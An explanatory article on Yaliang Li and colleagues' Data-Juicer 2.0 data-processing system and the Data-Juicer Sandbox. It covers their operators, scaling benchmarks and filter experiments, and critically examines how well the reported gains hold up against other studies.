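# Yaliang Li on Data-Juicer 2.0, the Data-Juicer Sandbox and data-centric model development

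## What did Yaliang Li and co-authors build, and what do they claim about data?

Data-Juicer is open-source software that turns raw text, images, video and audio into training sets for foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A group at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published the first version in 2023. Yaliang Li, a computer scientist in that group, earned a doctorate at the University at Buffalo, joined Alibaba in November 2018 and now works at its Tongyi Lab.

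Li is a corresponding author of two papers on the project. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (2025), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, describes the current software. *Data-Juicer Sandbox* (2025), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes a test bench for finding which kinds of data processing help a model. Daoyuan Chen and Yilun Huang are among the joint first authors of both. Li's published views on data come from joint papers like these, which give the team's position without identifying Li's own opinion.

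### How a recipe turns raw data into training data

Developers train a foundation model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data, such as web pages or captioned pictures. Post-training then adapts the model with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good example answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, where the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Raw data for either stage tends to be messy. For example, web pages repeat each other, and captions often have little to do with their pictures.

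Data-Juicer divides the repair work into operators, which are reusable processing steps. A filter operator computes a statistic for each sample and keeps or drops the sample based on that statistic. A mapper operator edits samples. A data recipe is an ordered list of operators with their settings.

Suppose a photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa comes from a shopping site with the caption "IMG 4471 free shipping", and a team sends the pair through a recipe of three steps. (The operators exist; the numbers here are invented.)

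1. An image filter computes an NSFW score, a classifier's estimate of how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable. The photograph scores 0.02, far below the team's limit of 0.5, and stays.
2. A captioning mapper runs a vision model on the photograph and replaces the shop's text with "a brown dog asleep on a grey sofa".
3. A similarity filter measures how well picture and caption match. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers so that matching pairs end up close together. The pair scores 0.31 against a minimum of 0.25, and goes into the training set.

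The order matters because if the similarity filter had run before the mapper, the shop's slogan would have scored badly and the team would have lost a usable photograph. But the two filters could swap places if nothing edited the sample between them, since neither changes it. The first version of Data-Juicer already used this flexibility to run quick filters before slow ones, so the slow ones had fewer samples to process.

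Data-Juicer also computes a statistic separately from deciding what to keep or drop, so a team can look at the scores across a whole dataset before choosing a cut-off. The team can't tell from the scores whether 0.25 is a good minimum for the model that will train on the result. A stricter minimum gives better-matched pairs but fewer of them, so it could make the model better or worse.

### The first version and its evidence

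*Data-Juicer* (Chen, Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presented a text-only system with just over 50 operators. The paper appeared at SIGMOD 2024, a database conference. Most open tools at the time each reproduced a single dataset. RedPajama, for example, rebuilt the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, and its code was hard to adapt to anything else. Data-Juicer supplied parts that users could assemble into new recipes, along with more than 20 ready-made ones.

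Data-Juicer judged text quality partly with a classifier, a simple statistical model that imitates the unpublished one OpenAI used for GPT-3. The team trained it to tell Wikipedia, books and a selected set of web pages from ordinary pages in Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web. High quality therefore means resemblance to an encyclopedia or a book. The classifier scored 97.5% on held-out examples by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. With GPT-3's selection rule, it kept 1.41% of Common Crawl pages, close to the 1.30% that the team estimated for OpenAI's classifier.

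The same method did much worse on computer code, where F1 fell to 61.6%. The team had used popularity as the sign of quality, taking files from projects with at least 1,372 GitHub stars as the good examples. They suspected that they had drawn the line between good and bad examples in the wrong place. Even the high score for English text shows only that the classifier reproduces a definition of quality chosen beforehand, not that the definition is useful for training a model.

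The classifier also fed an automatic search for good mixtures. In the paper's worked example, a team has M datasets and wants a sampling weight between 0 and 1 for each. The search tries different weights, removes duplicates from each mixture and looks for the highest value of

n/N + s

where N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in all M datasets together, n is the number in the mixture, and s is the mean quality score of the mixture. The first term rewards size and the second rewards quality. No language model trains at any point in this loop, which makes it cheap, and also means that the search optimises a stand-in for usefulness. Users could set benchmark scores as the target instead. But the authors themselves named the expense of evaluating recipes on real models as one of the main difficulties of the field.

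They did run some of those evaluations. The main result is a gain of up to 7.45% in average score over 16 benchmark tasks, but the figures behind it need explaining.

| Model | Training data | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1.3B | RefinedWeb | 350 billion | 33.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | The Pile | 300 billion | 33.96 |
| LLaMA-1.3B | RedPajama and the Pile, refined with Data-Juicer | 150 billion | 34.21 |
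| The same, trained further | plus unrefined instruction data | plus 15 billion | 35.04 |
| The same, trained further | plus refined instruction data | plus 4.7 billion | 36.76 |

The 7.45% is the relative gain from 34.21 to 36.76, about two and a half points. It compares a model before and after training on a new kind of data, instructions paired with good responses, so it doesn't measure the effect of cleaning data. The last two rows come closer to measuring that effect. Refined instruction data beat the unrefined version by 1.72 points, or 4.9%, with less than a third of the tokens.

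The Data-Juicer model leads Falcon and Pythia only slightly, although it was trained on at most half as many tokens. It beat Falcon on only seven of the 16 tasks, and its higher average came from large margins on a few of them, such as judging film reviews (80 against 55). These models also differ in more than their data. A better-controlled test kept the architecture and training settings the same and changed only the corpus. The refined data gave higher averages than the original RedPajama, alone or combined with the Pile, at 50, 100 and 150 billion tokens.

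The team had GPT-4 compare answers from two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. One was fine-tuned on 40,000 samples selected by a Data-Juicer recipe and the other on 40,000 drawn at random from the same sources. The recipe's version won 36 comparisons and lost 19, with 105 ties. The paper's more prominent figure, a 17.5% higher win rate, comes from a comparison with Alpaca, a different and somewhat larger dataset. The comparison with the random sample is more informative because it isolates the effect of selection.

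The results of *Data-Juicer* are fair evidence that careful data selection helped small language models in 2023. They explain little about why it helped, because the pre-training recipes applied dozens of operators at once and the better final score can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Two later systems

The Sandbox addresses that problem by training many small models on differently processed portions of the data and comparing each with a model trained on a random portion of the same size. The work is multimodal, with models that describe images, generate video from text or match pictures with captions. Li and co-authors first posted the paper in July 2024, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as a spotlight in 2025.

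Data-Juicer 2.0 followed in January 2025, and its paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, another leading conference, later that year. The system can spread a job over more than 10,000 processor cores. It added about 100 operators, almost three quarters of them for images, video or audio. The new text-only operators support post-training, for instance by improving the questions and responses in a dialogue. About 90% of the new operators are filters and mappers, which Chen and colleagues see as a sign of what users need.

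The subtitle of Data-Juicer 2.0 describes data processing "for and with foundation models". The "with" marks a change, because many operators in 2.0 run a large model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or the image generator SDXL, to score, describe or create samples. Simple rules are poor at grading the difficulty of a mathematics problem, for example, and Li and co-authors report that operators built on foundation models generally do better with less tuning.

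### What the authors claim about data

In the Sandbox paper, Chen and colleagues argue that research on models and research on data have been too separate. Model researchers improve algorithms and architectures and take the data as given, while data researchers process datasets without reference to the training of any particular model. Chen and colleagues think this is wasteful because when either the model or the data changes, a team may already have tuned the other to the old version and must then tune it again.

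Their second complaint is that teams rely on intuition. Teams scale up "cleaned" datasets although nobody has settled what makes a dataset clean or how to measure it. When a new version of a model does better, so many things have usually changed that no one can tell which helped. As a remedy, Li and co-authors propose data-model co-development, which means improving data and model together and using results from each to guide changes to the other.

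Work from outside Alibaba supports part of this diagnosis. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, observed that researchers had run thousands of experiments on algorithm design while treating datasets as finished wholes. They set up a competition in which the organisers fix the training code and computing budget, and participants choose the data. Everyone in the main track selects from the same pool of image-text pairs, 12.8 billion of them at the largest scale. A standard program then trains a CLIP model on each selection and tests it on 38 tasks. Datasets may differ in size, but every model sees the same number of samples, so it goes through a selection half as large twice as many times.

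DataComp is therefore hard to reconcile with any blanket claim that the field cleans data by intuition. It measured the effect of filtering on models at large scale a year before the Sandbox paper appeared. Li and co-authors know the work well and distinguish their own from it on other grounds. They write that DataComp isolates the data and holds the model fixed, whereas their approach treats data and models as "equally important".

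Calling data and models equally important is a weaker claim than putting data first. Li and co-authors do hold that data shapes performance, and they repeat the maxim "garbage in, garbage out". Their statement about equal importance describes how they work. They make it in a discussion of related research and do not derive it from any measurement of what effort on data achieves compared with effort on models.

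Like DataComp, the Sandbox fixes the model, its settings and the amount of compute within each basic comparison and varies only the data, so that differences in the results can be attributed to the data. Unlike DataComp, it covers several kinds of model rather than only CLIP, and it uses benchmark scores to choose the next data recipe. In the video experiments, Li and co-authors changed the training method as well as the data.

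Li co-wrote the fullest argument for treating data and models together, a survey published in a journal in 2025. In *The Synergy between Data and Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that data and models influence each other. Filtering is the clearest example of better data improving models. In DataComp, which the survey cites, the best filter at the largest scale raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by 6.9 percentage points compared with training on the unfiltered pool.

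The survey's example of the opposite direction is Segment Anything, a model that outlines the objects in a picture. Training such a model requires pictures with the outlines already drawn, which is slow work for people. As the model improved, it gradually took over the drawing from human annotators, and the resulting larger dataset improved the model again.

Qin and colleagues also state the idea mathematically as two nested problems. The outer problem is to find the model whose responses to contexts, such as an image with a question, are most similar to the right responses on average over the best dataset. The inner problem is to find that dataset, which they define as the one whose samples are most similar, by the same measure, to data from an ideal real-world distribution. No team can observe that ideal distribution, so the definition alone is not enough to decide which samples to keep.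 The Sandbox instead uses a measurable substitute, the benchmark scores of a model trained on the data.

The survey then separates two ways of solving the inner problem. In the "self-boosted" approach, the model in training improves its own dataset, as Segment Anything did. In the "externally-boosted" approach, people or an already capable model such as GPT-4V improve the dataset. In 2024, the survey found mostly externally-boosted work in the literature on multimodal language models. Self-boosting had worked for text-only models and for vision models, but for multimodal language models it was still largely a proposal.

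## How does Data-Juicer 2.0 process very large multimodal datasets?

Most operators are simple and handle each sample separately. Processing is difficult because there are so many samples and because operators need very different amounts of computation. Checking the shape of an image takes almost no time, while captioning it means running a large neural network. In the Data-Juicer 2.0 paper, Chen and colleagues argue that big-data engines such as Spark are better suited to complex queries that combine many records. They also worry about reliability, because an error late in a long job can waste terabytes of finished processing.

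Data-Juicer 2.0 has three layers. The capability layer contains the operators, the interface layer provides several ways to call them, and the runtime layer controls where they run, in what order and on how much hardware.

### Operators and interfaces

About half of the roughly 100 new operators create or alter data, for instance by generating an image from a caption, and nearly a third clean or analyse it.

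The filter `phrase_grounding_recall_filter` checks whether a picture contains the things its caption mentions. It first picks out the caption's noun phrases, such as "a brown dog" and "a grey sofa" in "a brown dog asleep on a grey sofa". It then passes them to a model such as Owl-ViT, which can look for any object described in words, and calculates recall, the share of phrases that the model finds in the picture. If the model finds the dog but not the sofa, recall is 0.5, and the filter would remove the pair if the minimum were set to 0.6. This is more specific than a CLIP score, which rates the caption as a whole. But the filter doesn't penalize a caption for leaving things out, so "a dog" would score 1.0 for the same picture.

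`video_motion_score_filter` measures how much movement a video clip contains. It samples frames at a set rate and estimates optical flow, meaning how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between frames. The score is the average size of these movements. A slideshow scores near zero. A football match scores high, but so does a still scene filmed with a shaky camera. One version of the operator runs a neural network called RAFT on a GPU, and the other needs only an ordinary processor.

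For judgements that still need people, a recipe can include an operator type called HumanOP. It sends samples to annotators through Label Studio, an open-source labelling tool, and collects their answers asynchronously, so they can work at their own pace. Chen and colleagues intend it for procedures such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, but they report no test of it.

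Users can write a recipe as a configuration file, call operators from Python or over the web, or drag them into a workflow in PAI-Designer, an Alibaba Cloud product. They can also describe the task to a chat agent. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to remove texts that are too short. The agent picks the text-length filter, shows how long the texts are and asks for a minimum and a maximum. The user answers 80 and 120, and the agent runs the filter. That range also removes every text longer than 120, although the user had only asked to remove short ones, so it's worth checking the agent's choices before a large job.

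### What happens when a recipe runs

Data-Juicer 2.0 first converts the data to a common format. Each sample contains text and the paths of its image, video or audio files. Placeholders in the text mark where each file belongs, which preserves the order of words and pictures on a page. Several samples can refer to the same file.

A single dataset interface then sends the job to one of three computing engines. Hugging Face Datasets runs on one machine, Ray spreads the work over a cluster, and MaxCompute is Alibaba's commercial cloud service. Users don't have to rewrite a recipe when they move from one machine to many. *Distributed Data Processing in Data-Juicer*, a page in Ray's documentation, confirms this for almost all operators.

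The software then runs individual operators on up to 1,000 randomly chosen samples to estimate each operator's speed and memory use. It uses the speeds to reorder filters where the order does not affect the result.

Data-Juicer 1.0 already merged filters that share some computation into one fused operator. It then put the fused operator last, on the assumption that it was the slowest. Version 2.0 estimates the speed instead. If the separate filters process v₁, v₂, … vₙ samples a second, the fused operator's speed is

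v = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ)

The formula adds the time each filter needs. If two filters run at 1,000 and 250 samples a second, 1,000 samples take one second plus four seconds, so the estimated fused speed is 200 samples a second. If another filter in the group runs at 150, version 2.0 puts the fused operator first, whereas version 1.0 would have put it last. The estimate is conservative because it counts the shared computation once for each filter.

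Chen and colleagues call the resulting order globally optimal. That claim is too strong, because the best order also depends on how many samples each filter drops, which the method leaves out. Suppose one filter handles 1,000 samples a second and drops 1% of them, while another handles 500 a second and drops 90%. For a million samples, running the faster filter first takes 1,000 + 1,980 = 2,980 seconds. The opposite order takes 2,000 + 100 = 2,100 seconds.

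The team tested operator fusion and reordering on 560,000 image-text pairs with a recipe of 13 operators, five of them fusible. The appendix reports that the two techniques together cut processing time for the fusible operators alone by up to 70.22%. In a simpler recipe with two fusible operators out of five, the corresponding saving was 46.09%.

The software uses the memory estimates to decide how many copies of a model-based operator fit on the available GPUs. The captioning model needs about 16 gigabytes, so four copies fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU and 32 fit on a machine with eight of them. Starting 64 copies, one for each processor, would have crashed the job. The team timed four model-based operators on 10,000 image-text pairs.

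| Operator | Time on processors | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Generate an image from text | 100 hours | about 1 hour |
| Caption an image | 8,669 seconds | 305 seconds |
| Compute an NSFW score | 103 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Compare image and text with CLIP | 73 seconds | 36 seconds |

Chen and colleagues credit automatic allocation with savings of up to 99%. But the test compares running with GPUs to running without them, so any tool that ran the same models on the same chips would achieve most of the gain. The specific benefit of automatic allocation is that users don't have to work out the number of copies themselves.

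Data-Juicer 2.0 processes samples in batches, whereas version 1.0 processed them one at a time. Batching cut processing time by up to 84%. A batch size of 100 gives most of the benefit, and the default is 1,000. Operators that read many image files also use several threads, so one thread can compute while another waits for the disk.

In version 1.0, a single damaged image could stop a job and lose the work already done. Version 2.0 records the error, replaces the bad data with empty samples and continues. By default it replaces the whole batch, so one damaged file could remove up to 999 good samples unless the team reprocesses the batch later. The software also saves its progress after each operator and queries a language model again if it returns a badly formed answer.

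The last measure is to split the data into 128-megabyte files before the job starts. When a dataset consists of a few large files, Ray has to split them and send the pieces across the network to every machine while the processors wait. On 12,800 cores, splitting the data in advance cut a run over 7 billion samples from more than 5,000 seconds to about 2,000, and peak network traffic fell from about 160 to 60 megabytes a second.

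### Speed at the largest scale

Data-Juicer 2.0 is best known for being able to process 70 billion samples in about two hours. The team made a dataset of that size by copying 560,000 image-text pairs 125,000 times. The pairs came from the training data of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The test therefore measures throughput on highly repetitive data. Real collections of that size would contain more unusual formats, damaged files and very long samples, which can all slow processing.

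The runs below all used Ray and recipes of five operators. The last column follows from the others.

| Samples | Recipe | Cores | Seconds | Samples per core per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | multimodal | 3,200 | 1,781 | 49 |
| 1.4 billion | multimodal | 3,200 | 7,084 | 62 |
| 7 billion, standard storage | probably text-only | 3,200 | 4,396 | 498 |
| 7 billion, faster storage | probably text-only | 3,200 | 1,625 | 1,346 |
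| 70 billion, faster storage | probably text-only | 3,200 | 14,617 | 1,496 |
| 70 billion, faster storage | probably text-only | 6,400 | 7,611 | 1,437 |

Doubling the cores made the largest job 1.92 times as fast, close to perfect scaling. But that job almost certainly processed only the text of each pair. On the same number of cores, 7 billion samples finished sooner than 1.4 billion had with the multimodal recipe. The texts are also short, about ten tokens each, so 70 billion of them total roughly 700 billion tokens. The more useful figure for multimodal data is 1.4 billion samples in two hours.

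Moving 7 billion samples to faster storage made the job 2.7 times as fast, about the same gain as splitting the files in advance. Which engine is faster depends on the type of data. MaxCompute processed text in about a quarter of Ray's time using half as many cores, but took 1.5 times as long as Ray on multimodal data. For a few hundred thousand samples, a single machine is usually enough, and adding more sometimes slowed text jobs.

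The team ran these experiments only once because of the cost. They add that their algorithms are deterministic, but this guarantees only the same output, not the same running time on a shared cloud network. All the tests in the paper measure speed. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on the processed data, so the results can't show whether processing improved it.

Removing near-duplicates is harder to spread over many machines because it requires comparing samples with each other. Data-Juicer uses MinHash to give each document a short fingerprint, which tends to be similar for similar documents, and then groups documents whose fingerprints match. It processed 5 terabytes of web text in 2.8 hours on 1,280 cores. The team's improved grouping method was 3.3 times as fast as their first version on Ray.

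Chen and colleagues compare this with NeMo Curator, a rival tool from NVIDIA, which they say took 1.8 hours to process 1.1 terabytes on 64 GPUs. The comparison is rough because the hardware and data differ, and the 1.1-terabyte figure appears to be wrong. NVIDIA's *The GPU-Accelerated Open Source Framework for Efficient Large Language Model Data Curation* gives the same time and number of GPUs, but for 1.1 trillion tokens of the RedPajama dataset. NVIDIA elsewhere puts RedPajama at 4.5 terabytes. At that size, NeMo Curator processed about 2.5 terabytes an hour and Data-Juicer about 1.8, whereas Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests that Data-Juicer was faster.

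NeMo Curator has since become faster. In 2026 NVIDIA reported removing near-duplicates from 8 terabytes in half an hour on four machines with newer GPUs. Data-Juicer's advantage is that it removes near-duplicates using only CPUs, which may be cheaper or easier to obtain than GPUs. Chen and colleagues list support for GPU-based engines like NeMo Curator's as future work.

### Use and development since the paper

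The name "2.0" refers to the redesign, not the software's release number. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed 1.6.1 as the latest release in late October 2026. It counted 213 code changes by 46 people over the previous year, so the project is active. It also counted 7,189 stars on GitHub but only 1,771 downloads in a month from PyPI, the main Python package index. The download count excludes people who install the software another way or use it through Alibaba's cloud products.

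The *Data-Juicer* home page now lists more than 200 operators. Releases in early 2026 added video operators for robotics, such as ones for estimating body poses and reconstructing hands. They also let each operator run in its own software environment, which prevents conflicts between libraries, and split Ray jobs into partitions to make recovery from failures easier. The page lists ByteDance, Xiaomi and NVIDIA among the users but doesn't describe what they use Data-Juicer for. The project's news archive links to firmer evidence of outside acceptance, the team's patch for reading large JSON files piece by piece. The maintainers of Apache Arrow, a widely used data library, merged it in 2025.

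### Tests by other groups

Two papers from 2026 compare Data-Juicer's speed with that of other tools, and both present a competing system. *VidaForge* (2026) describes a tool for preparing video data, built mainly by researchers in Shanghai. They ran Data-Juicer, VidaForge and NVIDIA's Cosmos Curator with the same algorithms, inputs and hardware, and averaged three runs. Data-Juicer was faster than VidaForge at converting video formats on 64 cores, but took about 107 seconds to detect scene changes, compared with VidaForge's 61. The choice of framework makes little difference when running the model takes most of the time, as in captioning. Captioning 10,000 clips on eight GPUs took 697 seconds with Data-Juicer, 642 with VidaForge and 763 with Cosmos Curator.

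*Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (2026) reports a less favourable result. On a recipe for video training data, Data-Juicer kept its GPUs busy only 28% of the time, against 95% for the paper's own system, which runs several models on one GPU at once and was up to 2.29 times as fast. In a related test, the GPUs sat idle for the first hour while CPUs finished the early steps. The paper cites the 2024 conference paper on Data-Juicer and gives no version number, so the tests may have used older software. But Data-Juicer 2.0 also runs each operator over the whole dataset before starting the next, unless the user selects batch-by-batch processing.

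*VidaForge* also identifies a problem that faster processing wouldn't fix. Data-Juicer's video deduplication compares a checksum of each video stream, so it finds only exact copies. If a dataset contains a clip and a recompressed or resized copy of it, both stay in the training set.

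## How does the Sandbox test what data processing does to a model?

A team using the Sandbox works in three stages, which Chen and colleagues call Probe-Analyze-Refine.

In the probe stage, the team sorts the samples by each filter's statistic in turn and divides them into equal low, middle and high pools. An aesthetics filter, for example, separates ugly, ordinary and attractive video clips. A random pool of the same size serves as the control. With N filters, there are therefore 3N + 1 pools, and the team trains one model on each with the same settings. The team measures a filter's effect by the relative change, which is the percentage by which a model's benchmark scores differ from those of the control model.

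The team then combines the filters that did best. A combined pool keeps only the samples that pass every filter, so it shrinks quickly as filters are added. Three unrelated filters that each keep a third of the data would together keep one sample in 27, or about 45,000 out of 1.2 million. The team arranges the pools as a pyramid, with the samples that pass all the filters at the top and larger pools of samples that pass fewer filters below.

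In the last stage, the team weighs data quality against volume. If the top pool is too small for a full training run, the team can train on it several times or add samples from the lower levels. Repetition keeps the quality high but adds no new samples, while data from the lower levels adds variety but is of lower quality. The team tries both on a small scale before the expensive run.

Data-Juicer's *User Guide* describes four kinds of job that run in order: probing the data or model, refining the recipe, processing and training, and evaluation. Ready-made components build, combine, duplicate and rank data pools. The guide's introductory example, which is simpler than the full workflow, adjusts a filter's thresholds by the k-sigma rule, removing samples more than k standard deviations from the average. The model trains only afterwards, so its results don't affect the thresholds unless the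 user sets up repeated trials.

### What the small runs cost

Chen and colleagues defend the many small runs with a cost comparison. If one full training run costs 1, a team that tries M recipes at full scale pays M. A team that makes m small runs, each at a fraction r of the full cost, and then trains once at full scale pays

1 + mr

With 22 filters there are 67 pools. At r = 0.01 the total is 1.67, less than the price of two full runs.

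The paper's own experiments used larger fractions. The image-to-text pools held about a sixth of the original data, so if computation is proportional to data, 67 runs bring the total to the equivalent of about 12 full-scale runs. The team ran each one three times, which raises the total to about 34. The video pools held a smaller fraction, 40,000 of 1.2 million clips, and 64 runs on them bring the total to about 3, or 5 if each is run twice. For image-to-text models, the method saves computation only if the team would otherwise have tried at least a dozen recipes at full scale.

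A team can make the small runs a smaller share of the total compute by reusing the recipe on larger models. If the final model takes ten times as much compute to train, the small runs take the same amount as before, so the total, measured in full runs of the final model, falls from about 12 to about 2. This works only if the best recipe for the small model is also good for the large one.

The experiments need modest compute in absolute terms. Each single-filter run finishes within a day on one A100 GPU. Chen and colleagues estimate that eight such GPUs could run all their CLIP experiments in about three days, their image-to-text experiments in about seven and their text-to-video experiments in about ten.

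### How far to trust a small run

The paper also gives a bound on the error of a small run, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far random outcomes stray from their expected value. If gains always lie between a and b, the chance that a small run overstates the gain by e or more is at most

exp(−2e² / (b − a)²)

The bound is loose. If gains can lie anywhere between −10% and +10%, it limits the probability of a 10-point overestimate, which is half that range, only to 0.61. Even for an error as large as the whole range, the limit is 0.14, so a single run can never give the 95% assurance that researchers usually want. Averaging three runs would lower the 0.61 to 0.22.

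The bound also covers only overestimates, so a team could still overlook a good filter, and it assumes that gains do not shrink at full scale. It applies to a pool chosen in advance, but the workflow picks the best of 67, and that pool's measured result is probably due in part to chance.

Experiments on language models give a better idea of the risk. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 text corpora. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which corpus would produce the better model at 1 billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The reliability depended heavily on the benchmark, and some benchmarks were hard to predict at every size.

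Using the same training settings for every pool, as the Sandbox does, looks fair but can mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. A slight increase in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, reversed the ranking. Their explanation approximates the change in a model's error after one step as

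−ηA + η²B

where η is the learning rate, A measures how well the training data points the model towards lower error on the test data, and B reflects the curvature of the error. Take one dataset with A = 3 and B = 20 and another with A = 2 and B = 5 (invented numbers). At η = 0.05 the first reduces the error more, by 0.100 against 0.088. At η = 0.08 the second does, by 0.128 against 0.112.

Wang and colleagues recommend a very low learning rate for the small runs, which makes the second term negligible. The ranking of 23 data recipes on a 125-million-parameter model trained this way almost matched their ranking on a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each recipe (the rank correlation was above 0.95). They tested only text pre-training, but the Sandbox's multimodal runs could have the same weakness.

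### Which filters helped

The team ran the full set of single-filter experiments on three main tasks. For image-to-text, they trained Mini-Gemini, which answers questions about pictures. For text-to-video, they trained EasyAnimate and scored its output on VBench, a benchmark with 16 measures of video quality and fidelity to the prompt. For the third task, they trained CLIP on data from the smallest track of DataComp. The table shows the best pools for each task.

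| Task | Pool | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text | high image NSFW score | +66.38 ± 32.65 |
| Image-to-text | few action words in the caption | +59.90 ± 46.49 |
| Image-to-text | low language score | +49.90 ± 53.82 |
| Text-to-video | high aesthetics score | +0.96 ± 0.13 |
| Text-to-video | low video NSFW score | +0.82 ± 0.36 |
| Text-to-video | high match between frames and text | +0.79 ± 0.15 |
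| CLIP | high image-text similarity, by CLIP | +39.53 |
| CLIP | high image-text similarity, by BLIP | +25.39 |
| CLIP | low image NSFW score | +12.18 |

The language score is a classifier's confidence that the text is in the expected language. BLIP is another model that matches pictures with text. The main table of the Sandbox paper gives only the averages. The spreads are in an appendix, except for the CLIP results, which have none.

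The image-to-text gains are very uncertain, and none is statistically significant by the usual standard. For the low language score, the spread over three runs is larger than the gain. Even for the high NSFW score, if the spread is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15% to +147%. The most certain results are small losses, such as −3.71 ± 0.39 for the longest captions. Some of the large percentages may come from benchmarks where the control model scored close to zero, since a rise from 2 points to 6 counts as +200%.

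The video effects are tiny but more consistent. The pool with the lowest aesthetics scores lost 0.98%, the middle one gained 0.13% and the highest gained 0.96%, and the results varied little between two runs. The effects may be small partly because the team used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a few added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

For CLIP, the ordering by image-text similarity is equally clear and the effect is large, from −32.57% in the low pool to +39.53% in the high one. However, the filter uses a good CLIP model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is a form of distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one, here through the examples the existing model is used to select. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) makes the same criticism of CLIP-based filtering in general, that the gain mixes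 the benefit of selecting data with the benefit of reusing what the older model learned.

*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) nevertheless describes filtering with a pre-trained model as particularly effective for models of this type. But the +39.53% does not measure the value of clean data alone. The best CLIP result from a filter that needs no trained model is +9.78%, for captions with many words.

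Chen and colleagues conclude that closely matching text to its picture or video is crucial for all three tasks. But high recall in phrase grounding, which checks whether a picture contains the things its caption names, came with a gain of 49.39 ± 29.83% for image-to-text and a loss of 10.60% for CLIP. Short captions may explain the loss, because they reach full recall easily and CLIP did better with longer ones.

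They also conclude that image-to-text and CLIP models learn better from captions with few actions, while video models learn better from captions with many. The evidence is weak, because the full CLIP ranking has no entry for action words and the video gain is only 0.37 ± 0.28%.

A smaller set of experiments fine-tuned InternVL-2.0 to write captions. Training on the pool with the shortest captions gave the best result, a gain of only 0.76%, while training on the pool with the longest captions led to a loss of 11.36%. The benchmark probably contributed to this result, because it compares the model's output with reference captions and the model was asked for a single sentence. When that request was reworded, the same model's result ranged from −1.67% to +0.94%, a wider spread than the one among the ten best filters.

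The team then repeated the filter tests, starting from the model trained on short captions. Seven filters appear in the top ten of both rounds, although the paper's text says eight. With 23 statistics ranked, chance alone would give an overlap of about four. Caption length, the top filter in the first round, dropped out of the top ten, presumably because the model had already learned to write short captions.

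The Sandbox can also test mappers, and the team tried two on the image-to-text task. Replacing each picture with one generated from its caption improved results by 13.45 ± 11.33%, while rewriting the captions with BLIP worsened them by 1.07 ± 0.65%. Chen and colleagues think the generated pictures helped because they showed the caption's main objects more clearly and left out clutter such as watermarks.

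### Does one kind of model need diversity and another quality?

Image-to-text models did best on data with high NSFW scores, whereas video and CLIP models did best on data with low ones. Chen and colleagues infer that diversity matters more for image-to-text models and quality for the other two. They reason that high-scoring pictures are rare and unusual, so a pool of them is more diverse. They reason the same way about text with low language scores.

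A high pool is the third of the dataset with the highest scores. If most of the pictures are harmless, most of that third will be harmless too, with slightly raised scores. The result therefore doesn't show that explicit pictures improve a model. The benchmarks also don't test whether the model produces unsuitable output, so a team that ranked pools by benchmark scores alone would miss that harm.

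To measure diversity more directly, the team computed the entropy of the words in each pool's captions,

−Σ P(w) log P(w)

where P(w) is the share of all words that are the word w. Entropy is higher when captions use more words and use them more evenly. The image-to-text results can be set against it.

| Image-to-text pool | Word entropy | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW score, low | 6.97 | +7.13 |
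| NSFW score, middle | 7.35 | +18.44 |
| NSFW score, high | 7.29 | +66.38 |
| Language score, low | 7.47 | +49.90 |
| Language score, middle | 7.32 | +0.85 |
| Language score, high | 6.98 | −1.43 |

The high NSFW pool may have helped for some reason other than diversity, or by luck, given the spread. The middle NSFW pool has higher word entropy but gained less than a third as much, and the middle language pool has slightly higher entropy but gained almost nothing. Word entropy is an imperfect measure of diversity, though, since it describes the captions and only indirectly the pictures.

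For video, the pool with the lowest entropy did best under both filters, which fits the claim that diversity matters less for video. But under the language filter, the differences are at most 0.3 points, well within the noise.

*FineVision* (2025), which presents an open training dataset for image-to-text models, reports a conflicting result on selecting for quality. It tested four quality scores produced by prompting a model, and filtering by them generally did no better than training on all the data. The filtered sets were smaller than the full one, unlike in the Sandbox's comparison, and the paper limits its conclusion to those four scores.

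In contrast, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from a data-curation company, reports that the company's curation raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score over nine benchmarks by 7.2 percentage points, with architecture, training method and computation held fixed. So data selection can help models of this kind, but selecting by a plausible quality score does not guarantee an improvement.

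### Why the best filters don't simply add up

Chen and colleagues combined the three best filters for each task to test whether their benefits add up, as teams often assume when they stack filters to remove more bad data.

For video, filtering for both low NSFW scores and a high match between frames and text gave a gain of 2.48%, more than the sum of their separate gains (1.61%). Adding the aesthetics filter, the best single filter, reduced the gain to 1.88%. That is still better than any single filter, and the drop of 0.6 points is no larger than the spread between repeated runs for some of the video pools.

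For image-to-text, selecting data with high NSFW scores was the best single choice but generally made combinations worse. The filters for action words and language worked better as a pair. For CLIP, the similarity filter alone beat every combination that included it.

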